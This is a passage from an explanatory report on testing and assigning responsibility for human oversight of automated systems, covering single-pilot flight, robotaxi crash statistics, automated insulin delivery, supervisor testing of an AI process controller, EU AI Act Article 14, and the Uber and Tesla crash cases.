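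Cross-checking was the hardest task to replace. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. One error doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but an alarm for incapacitated pilots would not have caught this one, because the pilot was awake and working. Pilots who expected the medical emergency to get worse and woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited.

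The study had few participants, and the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. The researchers therefore could not judge how well those systems would work, and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not show that the proposal is unsafe, but it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers, who can meet it only by letting someone test their designs.

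US accident data for 1980 to 1989 include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation in charter and similar flights. These led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The charter aircraft had much less automation than manufacturers now propose, so the comparison probably overstates the risk of flying a new airliner with one pilot. It is still strong evidence that the second pilot has been an effective backup.

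### The regulator's position since the study

EASA accepted that nobody could demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits, and decided that new technology must first be shown to help in normal two-pilot flights. Gilbert reported the decision in June 2025 in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. Earlier that year, FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* had reported that a ruling would not come until the end of the decade.

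EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) now lists the rulemaking task as on hold, under a new title about "smart cockpits". Rules on AI are moving ahead separately. The plan schedules a first decision on trustworthy AI for 2027, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) describes a move towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. European airliners may therefore get AI in the cockpit and still keep both pilots.

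It is sensible to test an incapacitation alarm while there are still two pilots on board. The airline can then compare the alarm with what the other pilot notices, and count its misses and false alarms before anyone depends on it. Such flights cannot show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, so manufacturers would still need simulator trials for that.

Permission to fly alone also depends on conditions that someone has to enforce, such as extra training, and a safety case that relies on them is weak if they are not met. In September 2026 the US regulator withdrew exemptions that had let specially trained pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation jets that normally require two pilots. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that a review had found "widespread noncompliance" with the exemptions.

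### Crash rates without a driver

Robotaxis provide the strongest evidence for removing the person, because they already drive without one on a large scale. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest comparison with human drivers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, announced a separate comparison covering earlier years.

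| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| All police-reportable crashes | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |
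| Crashes with pedestrians | 93% fewer | – |
| Crashes with cyclists | 86% fewer | – |
| Crashes with motorcyclists | 82% fewer | – |

Carscoops also reports that the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies that the cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

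The IIHS study matters because the insurers' researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies have to report even very minor collisions, while people often don't report them. The researchers examined 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of them to the police (Carrier Management, 2026). Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. The resulting rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive).

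That judgement could be wrong, but only a large error would remove Waymo's advantage. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. It would reach that number only if about 139 of the 577 crashes that the researchers set aside for all companies were driverless Waymo crashes that they wrongly excluded. Human drivers also fail to report about 60% of crashes that cause only property damage and 32% of those that cause injuries, according to estimates in Carscoops. A comparison that uses only reported human crashes will understate Waymo's advantage unless it corrects for this.

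*Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, their crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain part of the San Francisco result.

### Which human to compare with

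Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares its crash rate with the average for human drivers in the same areas. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA calls this benchmark "way too low". The UN rules for automated driving use a competent and careful driver as the benchmark instead.

Suppose a careful driver has 40% fewer crashes than the average one. Against that driver, Waymo's 82% advantage in injury crashes would shrink to a still large 70%, but its 35% advantage in San Francisco would become a disadvantage of about 8%. The average driver is the fairer comparison for estimating how many crashes robotaxis prevent if they replace ordinary driving. If they mostly replace professional drivers or bus journeys, the benefit will be smaller.

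Crash rates per mile also don't account for how many miles each journey takes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has fewer people in it to injure, which partly explains a low injury rate. A robotaxi that drives two miles for every passenger mile also has twice the exposure of someone driving their own car straight to their destination. This would reduce an 82% advantage per mile to 64% per passenger mile, though conventional taxis drive empty miles too.

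The crash figures also leave out some of what the rest of the system does. Waymo's cars still depend on remote assistants, and a car that blocks an ambulance, as one did in the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, may harm someone without appearing in any crash count. A city weighing the whole system therefore needs records of obstructions and delays as well as crashes, though these omissions don't make it likely that human drivers are safer than Waymo's cars on the same streets.

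### How many miles are enough

The large advantage in injury crashes is easier to establish than an advantage in deaths, because deaths are so rare. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. If fatal events happen independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is

P(no events) = e^(−rm)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a company needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

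m = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

For a rate of one fatal event per 100 million miles, the required distance *m* is about 300 million miles without a fatal event. Each fatal event increases the required distance.

| Fatal events | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore have been slightly too few even with no deaths. A good system can also fail this test by bad luck. One with a true rate of half the limit would still have a 78% chance of at least one fatal event in 300 million miles.

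Atlanta shows the same problem on a smaller scale. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports statistically significant reductions there in injury crashes and airbag deployments over 5.4 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, so a system no safer than human drivers would have none about 30% of the time. Waymo would need about 13.5 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash to show an improvement, and by June it had driven 8.6 million.

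The calculation also assumes the system stays the same. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If it replaced its software every quarter and treated each version as new, a quarter without a death would show only that the rate was below six deaths per 100 million miles. Companies avoid restarting the count by arguing that a new version is at least as good as the last, which they have to support with simulation and tests. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand, so even a very long record is little evidence of how safe they would be on other roads.

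Airlines would need more evidence. If two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident per five million flights, an airline group would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that single-pilot cruise is as safe. At 1,000 trial flights a day, that would take about 41 years. Aviation regulators therefore cannot wait for accident statistics and have to rely mainly on the task-by-task comparison, which the proposal for a lone pilot failed.

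### Insulin delivery without meal announcements

Automated insulin delivery raises the same question in a much smaller control loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, software calculates a dose and a pump delivers the insulin. Most systems are hybrids, which adjust the background dose automatically but rely on the user to announce meals, usually by estimating how much carbohydrate they contain.

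A meal announcement gives the software information it cannot get from the sensor in time. Food can raise glucose within minutes, while injected insulin takes about an hour or more to have its greatest effect, so software that waits for glucose to rise will deliver insulin too late. If it then gives a large dose to catch up, glucose may later fall too low, and the pump cannot remove the insulin.

In 2021 Tsoukas and colleagues compared a hybrid insulin system, in which the user announces meals, with a fully automated one in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Glucose was in the target range for a median of 78.1% of the time with the hybrid and 74.3% with the fully automated system, a difference of about 55 minutes a day. The trial could not rule out that the fully automated system was more than six percentage points worse. That system also delivered pramlintide, a drug that slows digestion, so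 the result does not isolate the effect of removing meal announcements.

Users can also do part of the task. Petrovski and colleagues (2023) had 34 adolescents either count carbohydrates precisely or choose from three preset meal sizes. Those who counted were in range 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% for those who used the presets, a difference of about an hour and 40 minutes a day. Some families may gladly accept that to avoid doing arithmetic at every meal.

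The result can reverse with a different comparison. Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested a fully automated system in 26 adults whose glucose was poorly controlled with an ordinary pump and a sensor. Their time in range rose from about 36% to 50%. This is far below the hybrid results, but those came from different people. A person who often forgets to announce meals would not get the full benefit of a hybrid, so full automation may suit that person better, even if it is worse for a diligent user. These trials were too small to compare how often rare emergencies occur, such as a severe fall in glucose.

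### Who gains and who bears the risk

An insulin pump user who stops announcing meals avoids that work but also bears most of the risk. A well-informed adult can reasonably accept slightly worse glucose control in return for an easier life, and can go back to announcing meals if full automation works badly.

In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined a campaign to keep two pilots on every flight. Its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes a union leader who calls the proposal to remove one "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The unions are also defending their members' jobs, but the tasks they say a second pilot does, such as checking decisions, sharing the workload and taking over from a sick colleague, closely match those for which Rutten and colleagues could not find replacements.

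Both sides tend to overstate how certain the financial gain is. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new systems, procedures and training, and foresaw no savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Relaxing those limits would be a second rule change, with its own effects on fatigue.

Robotaxi companies save the cost of a driver, while pedestrians and cyclists share the road with the cars whether or not they agree to. So far both groups appear to be among the main beneficiaries, given the reductions of 93% and 86% in crashes involving them. An overall average would not show this, and in another system it could hide harm to such a group. A vehicle that halved total injuries but doubled them among wheelchair users would still pass a test of equivalent safety based on averages. The designer should therefore compare risks separately for each group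 that did not choose to take part.

### Why a restricted area helps

A company can make a stronger case for removing the person if it limits where and when the system operates. A robotaxi confined to mapped streets in a warm city does not need to replace the driver's skill on snow. The company can compare its crashes with those of people on the same streets, and it collects evidence faster because every mile is driven in similar conditions. It can also withdraw from part of the area when something goes wrong, as Waymo did when it paused driverless trips on freeways in November 2026.

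The restriction has to cover conditions as well as places. A power cut or a new construction closure can change a familiar street within minutes, so the car must detect that it is outside the conditions it was approved for and reach a fallback state. Each extension to new places or conditions also needs its own evidence. A company that had tested its cars only in Phoenix could not have assumed the same advantage in San Francisco.

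Hybrid insulin systems already use this kind of restriction. Users normally have no meals to announce while they sleep, so the software can control their glucose then without help.

Limiting a lone pilot to cruise also excludes take-off and landing, but only until something goes seriously wrong. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it then has to descend and land. The lone pilot most needs help at that point, and the other pilot may have been asleep a minute earlier. A manufacturer could make a better case for a lone pilot in cruise if the aircraft had repeatedly diverted and landed by itself on flights with both pilots awake.

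## Testing oversight and assigning responsibility

Test flights can show that an aircraft is able to divert and land by itself. If the design still relies on a person, the company has to test the person and the automation together, because each may perform well alone but badly in combination. Few developers study this. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) examined 22 research projects on AI and autonomous machines and found that only one had used a method for studying the wider work system. In that project, on AI for ambulance response in Wales, researchers observed and interviewed staff to learn how their tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings fitted together. Without such a study, a company may test its operators in a quiet simulator, although in the real control room they also answer the telephone and sign permits.

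### From unsafe actions to test scenarios

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a systematic way to choose what to test. The analyst lists every command that a person or a controller can give and checks four ways each one could cause harm. The table shows this analysis for two commands on the distillation column.

| How the command becomes unsafe | The AI adds steam | The operator stops the AI |
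|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The column is short of heat and the AI does nothing | A level sensor drifts and the operator lets the AI carry on |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The AI responds to a false high reading | The operator interrupts an odd but correct valve movement |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI adds steam after the feed has stopped | The operator stops the AI after the column has run dry |
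| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The AI keeps adding steam while the real level falls | The operator hands control back before anyone has replaced the sensor |

The analyst then asks why a competent person might make each mistake. For example, an operator might hand control back too soon because the display shows a normal level. That explanation provides a test scenario, including what the display should show. STPA does not estimate how likely these events are, so it can only supplement the risk calculations described earlier.

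### Inserting faults that look like AI faults

A simulated test of oversight is harder and more useful when the AI behaves plausibly while being wrong than when it freezes or opens every valve at once, which any operator would notice. The University of York's guidance *Considering human-machine interaction* gives examples of plausible failures in an imaginary infusion pump that controls patients' blood sugar. In one, the pump has managed patients with sepsis well before, but this time it fails to recognise that the patient needs tighter control. The pump appears to be working normally, so the nurse has to know enough about the patient to doubt it.

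For the column, the engineers can run the real trained controller in the simulator and corrupt one of its inputs. The controller then makes its own mistakes, which are more realistic than scripted ones. The engineers should also run each scenario with nobody intervening, so they can tell useful interventions from harmful ones.

The test needs trained operators working in their normal crews with their normal duties. As in practice drills, faults should come without warning, and most sessions should have no faults. Some sessions should include correct but unusual AI behaviour. Otherwise, a crew that stops the AI whenever it looks odd would get a perfect score.

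The company should record four results separately:

- whether the crew noticed the fault
- whether its response was correct
- how long it took from the moment the fault became detectable until the plant was safe
- how many harmful interventions it made

A crew can notice a fault but respond wrongly or too late. The slowest response times matter more than the average, for the same reason as in takeovers.

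### What eight crews can prove

Suppose a company tests eight crews, the number in the Halden experiment on computerised procedures. Each crew meets one unannounced sensor fault and five episodes in which the AI behaves oddly but correctly. If every crew corrects the fault, the true success rate could still be well below 100%. The lower limit *p* at 95% confidence comes from

p⁸ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

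| Crews that correct the fault | Observed rate | Lower 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 69% |
| 7 of 8 | 88% | 53% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 40% |

A perfect result from eight crews therefore does not support the usual process-safety claim that an operator fails at most one time in ten. Supporting that claim would take 29 successes in a row, or 46 trials with one failure. A claim of one failure in a hundred would take 299 successes in a row.

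The limit on harmful interventions is even less reassuring. If the eight crews go through 40 episodes of odd but correct behaviour without intervening harmfully, the true rate of harmful interventions could still be as high as 7.2% per episode. If such episodes occur once a week in the real plant, that rate would mean almost four harmful interventions a year. If the AI makes one dangerous error a year, the supervisor can prevent at most one accident a year, so even perfect results from all eight crews cannot show that supervision does more good than harm. With a detection rate of 69%, showing that would take about 225 episodes without a harmful intervention.

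Comparing two designs is no easier. Suppose a new display raises the share of crews that correct the fault from 60% to 90%. An experiment with eight crews on each display would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in ten, so a company could easily drop a much better display.

Giving each crew several faults in one session produces more data, but after the first surprise the crew is watching for another. It is better to spread the trials over time. A plant with five crews, each in the simulator four times a year, could include a surprise fault in half of the 20 yearly sessions and reach 29 trials in almost three years. The crews would still meet faults far more often than in the plant, so the results would probably overstate how well they perform there. The results would also apply mainly to those five crews, although those are the people the company needs to know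 about.

Small tests are still worth running because they can reveal a bad arrangement, though they are much less able to confirm a good one. If three of eight crews miss a fault, the company knows it has a serious problem, and watching those crews may show why.

### Logging what happens in operation

Once the AI is running, the company can collect more evidence from the plant. For each override, it should log the readings, the AI's intended action, the model version, what the operator's screen showed, what the operator did and why. It should also log near misses, such as when an interlock stops the AI, and replay both the overrides and the near misses in the simulator.

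The override rate alone reveals little about how well people supervise an AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reports that Spanish police followed a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system was usually right or that officers rarely questioned it. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and an excellent supervisor and a careless one each accept 95% of the proposals. The excellent supervisor overrides the 50 wrong ones, while the careless one, who overrides 50 at random, catches two or three errors and rejects about 47 correct proposals.

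A low rate can also mean that people are afraid to disagree. When Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories, advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. It recommends that outside auditors examine workload, interfaces, training and organisational culture as well as the technology. It also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated anomalies during the work that refresh operators' attention and give the company a record of how alert they are.

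### Retesting after an update

A new version of the AI may make fewer errors and still be harder to supervise. Operators who learned that the old version performs poorly in cold weather may watch for that and miss that the new one performs poorly when the feedstock changes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) treats it as an open problem how often to repeat tests with people, whether after updates or changes of staff.

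A full retest after every update is rarely feasible. If 29 surprise trials take nearly three years and the company updates its model every quarter, it will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. A practical compromise is to test the new version without people first, by running it through every logged override, near miss and test fault and comparing its actions with those of the old one. If it fails in new ways, or moves the valves in patterns the operators would not recognise, the crews need new training and at least a small test. If it behaves almost the same, the earlier results are still reasonable evidence. The company should also be willing to leave a working model alone, since each change makes the company's knowledge of the supervisors less reliable.

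### Article 14 as a set of tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation using the system.

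The European Commission's *Article 14* then lists five things that overseers must be able to do. A company can check each one with a form or an experiment.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a checklist would record | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Attended a course | Share of surprise faults noticed; ability to pick out situations the AI cannot handle |
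| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Signed a warning about automation bias | Errors made with wrong advice, compared with errors made with no advice |
| Interpret its output correctly | Received a manual | Accuracy in predicting what the AI and the plant will do next |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | Has authority on paper | Correct overrides and harmful ones, with no call to a manager |
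| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | The stop button exists | Time from pressing the button to a safe state, from the worst starting point |

Langer and colleagues describe the same choice between checklists and experiments. Checklists need few resources, but a company can complete one without having effective oversight. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they need time, money and people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer. A checklist seems too weak for a physical system whose failure could kill someone, even when every answer is clear, because none of the entries in the checklist column shows that anyone would catch a fault.

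The second duty is the weakest safeguard because it covers only awareness of automation bias, and a person can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer controls the workload, staffing and time pressure that make over-reliance more likely. A provider could meet its duty with a good warning and never learn that one overseer is checking 82 decisions in 20 minutes.

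The fifth duty also needs care with systems such as aircraft and cars, which cannot simply stop wherever they are. Their tests have to cover the whole manoeuvre that follows a stop command.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents immediately. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It says the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the AI behaves abnormally.

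Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is a short period for detecting rare faults. If dangerous errors occur at random once a year on average, there is about a 61% chance that six months of logs will contain none. A plant affected by the seasons should keep at least a full year of logs, where data protection law allows.

No official pass mark exists for any of these tests. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a guide to complying with Article 14, but European standards for the Act are late. Their absence was one reason the EU postponed the rules.

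### Which systems, and from when

The EU changed the dates in July 2026 through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cited here in the edition published by the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

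Several of the machines in earlier sections come under neither date. Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* divides products into two sections. Those in Section A must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, while most of the Act does not apply to those in Section B, and the EU relies on the law for their sector instead.

| Physical system | Where the oversight duties come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
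| AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | Article 14, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres | Article 14, through Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
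| Cars, farm vehicles, trains, marine equipment and unmanned aircraft | Sectoral law | Set by each sector |

An automated insulin pump could therefore fall directly under Article 14, while a robotaxi would not. The infrastructure uses in the first row follow the summary by Sharma and Pursiainen, who add that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

A controller like the one at Yokkaichi might be exempt from the high-risk rules if a European plant used it. The amended Act does not treat AI used only to optimise performance as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The company could argue that the interlocks prevent such danger, but that argument is reasonable only if the AI cannot defeat the interlocks or wear them out by triggering them too often.

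The Act also exempts high-risk systems sold before the relevant date until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to recitals published by EUR-Lex, companies may keep selling units of the same type and model. This gives companies a reason to avoid large updates, which may keep operators familiar with the AI but may also leave known weaknesses in place.

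### Machinery rules and industrial control

According to *Machine head* (Murphy, 2026), the main provisions of the EU's Machinery Regulation apply from 20 January 2027. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of higher-risk machinery that an outside body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving. A machine-learning system that stops a robot when someone approaches could fall into this category.

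Under EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless cart, must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it and stop it remotely. The machine must not operate when that function is inactive. An engineer can test this by cutting the communication link, but also needs to find out whether a person supervising several carts would react to an alert in time.

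The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, that reflect those in the AI Act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers have to comply with the general machinery rules for up to 18 months before the AI-specific ones take effect.

The most relevant official guidance for industrial control comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the American agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises companies to understand the AI's risks, check that they need AI for the task, test and govern it, and ensure that people and fail-safe mechanisms can take over. It holds people responsible for functional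 safety and warns that relying on AI can erode operators' skills. The guidance is voluntary and sets no detection rates or response times, so plant owners can use it to decide what to examine but must set their own performance targets.

### Humanwashing

If testing supervisors is so demanding, a company may be tempted to name an overseer and do nothing more. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. The paper argues that "human in the loop" has become a reassuring phrase that does not specify what the person sees, when they can act or whether their actions make any difference.

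The phrase can also have legal consequences. Some protections in EU data law cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal reviewer may remove those protections. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what many of them require.

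Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop" because a decision about a loan or a benefit does not feed back into its own inputs. This part of their argument fits physical systems poorly, since a distillation column does have a loop and a person can have a definite place in it. But that makes a vague claim that a person is in the loop easier to expose, because an engineer can ask which signal reaches the operator, which valve the operator can move, and how long both take.

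Their short position paper has no new data and proposes surveys and observation of real overseers as future work. It also advises readers to suspect humanwashing wherever a person has no evident effect on decisions. That is too strict for rare failures, since a good supervisor may go for years without needing to act, and a small test may not show any benefit. Process-safety engineers use a fairer rule, which gives an untested operator no credit in the risk calculation. The company may keep the operator, but the rest of the system has to be safe enough without one.

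### The moral crumple zone

The operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both stressed the operators' errors, although confusing displays and automation had contributed to them.

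Similarly, if a control-room operator misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures gave so little help. Operators can be at fault, but an investigation that stops with them will leave the next operator with the same problems.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but according to the EDPS, she was watching a television show on her phone.

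US accident investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. It then waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless braking. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any human to respond.

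The safety driver could steer and brake, and the investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining driver was watching. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

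Prosecutors charged only the driver. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

This case is only partly a moral crumple zone, because the driver neglected a task she could have done and deserved some blame. However, decades of research had shown that people watching reliable automation stop paying attention, and Uber could have acted on that research before it put a driver in the car. The company faced less criminal liability than the driver, although it had more influence over the risk.

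### A jury divides the blame

A civil court reached a different result in a case about assisted driving. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

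The Tesla driver had at least as much control as the driver in Tempe. He could steer and brake, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored them poorly and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The driver testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

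In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The percentages are one jury's judgement of fault. They don't measure how much control each party had, and other courts may divide responsibility differently. But the verdict shows that a court can hold a driver mainly responsible for a crash and still make the manufacturer pay for having made the driver's mistake more likely. A carmaker that expects to bear a third of the blame has a reason to monitor its drivers better, even if it thinks most of them behave well.

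### Is meaningful human control a usable criterion?

Philosophers and lawyers often say that people must keep "meaningful human control", an idea that first became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises the best-known definition, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. It requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons (*tracking*) and that its behaviour be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences (*tracing*).

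Tracking means that the AI should respond to people's reasons for running the column, such as making good rubber without letting the column run dry. When a sensor drifts, the AI follows the wrong reading and stops responding to those reasons. Engineers can test for this in the simulator, for instance by letting the real level fall while the reading stays normal and checking whether anything in the system reacts. Tracing means that someone understood this weakness and had the power to fix it. An auditor can ask who approved the use of a single sensor and whether that person knew the risk.

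The definition has a clear advantage over simply requiring a human in the loop, because it does not require anyone to be able to intervene at the last moment. An airbag meets both conditions, since it responds to a good reason and its behaviour traces back to engineers who understood it. The Uber car had a human in the loop but met neither condition well. Its software did not respond adequately to a pedestrian crossing the road, and the driver could not have known how it would misclassify the pedestrian.

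The concept is incomplete as a design criterion because it does not specify how reliably the system must respond, whose reasons prevail when they conflict, or how well the responsible person must understand the system. A manager might want to save steam while the operator wants a wider safety margin, and an AI could track either person's reasons. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whom Wilson and colleagues cite, identifies problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility with the concept when it is applied to lethal weapons. The steering experiment by George and colleagues showed that asking operators whether they feel in control does not solve the measurement problem either.

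The idea is therefore most useful for finding questions to ask at the start of a design. To answer them, the designer still needs data on detection rates, harmful interventions and times. Crick describes control as a property of the wider system that depends on whether the responsible person has the information, time, technical means and permission to act. A company can test each of these. A British parliamentary committee reached a compatible conclusion in September 2026, that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough.

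### Why someone still has to answer

A serious reply to critics of named overseers is that making "the system" responsible may leave nobody responsible. Everyone involved in the column could assume that someone else was checking the sensors. Preston and colleagues note that unclear responsibility can itself lead to accidents, because nobody keeps track of the technology's condition and people miss hazards. Victims also need someone who can explain what happened and put it right, and an AI cannot lose its licence or pay damages.

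This is a good argument for naming people, but not only the operator. Several people make decisions that affect the column's safety, and each can answer for the part they control. One manager approves the limits on the AI, another decides how many operators are on shift and what else they have to do, and an engineer accepts each new model version. The operator answers for following the procedure with the information and time available. Billings's principle that responsibility requires authority applies to all of them.

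Test results can help investigators assign responsibility fairly after an accident. Investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they consider whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. Suppose an operator misses a drifting sensor, and crews in earlier surprise trials missed the same fault in 12 of 29 attempts. Treating the miss as a personal failing would then be unreasonable, and the manager who counted the operator as a safeguard would have more to explain. If the crews had caught the fault every time, investigators would have reason to look more closely at the operator and at whether fatigue, staffing or a faulty display made the conditions different from those in the trials. The company should therefore keep its test results for as long as the system is running, and an operator under investigation should be entitled to see them.
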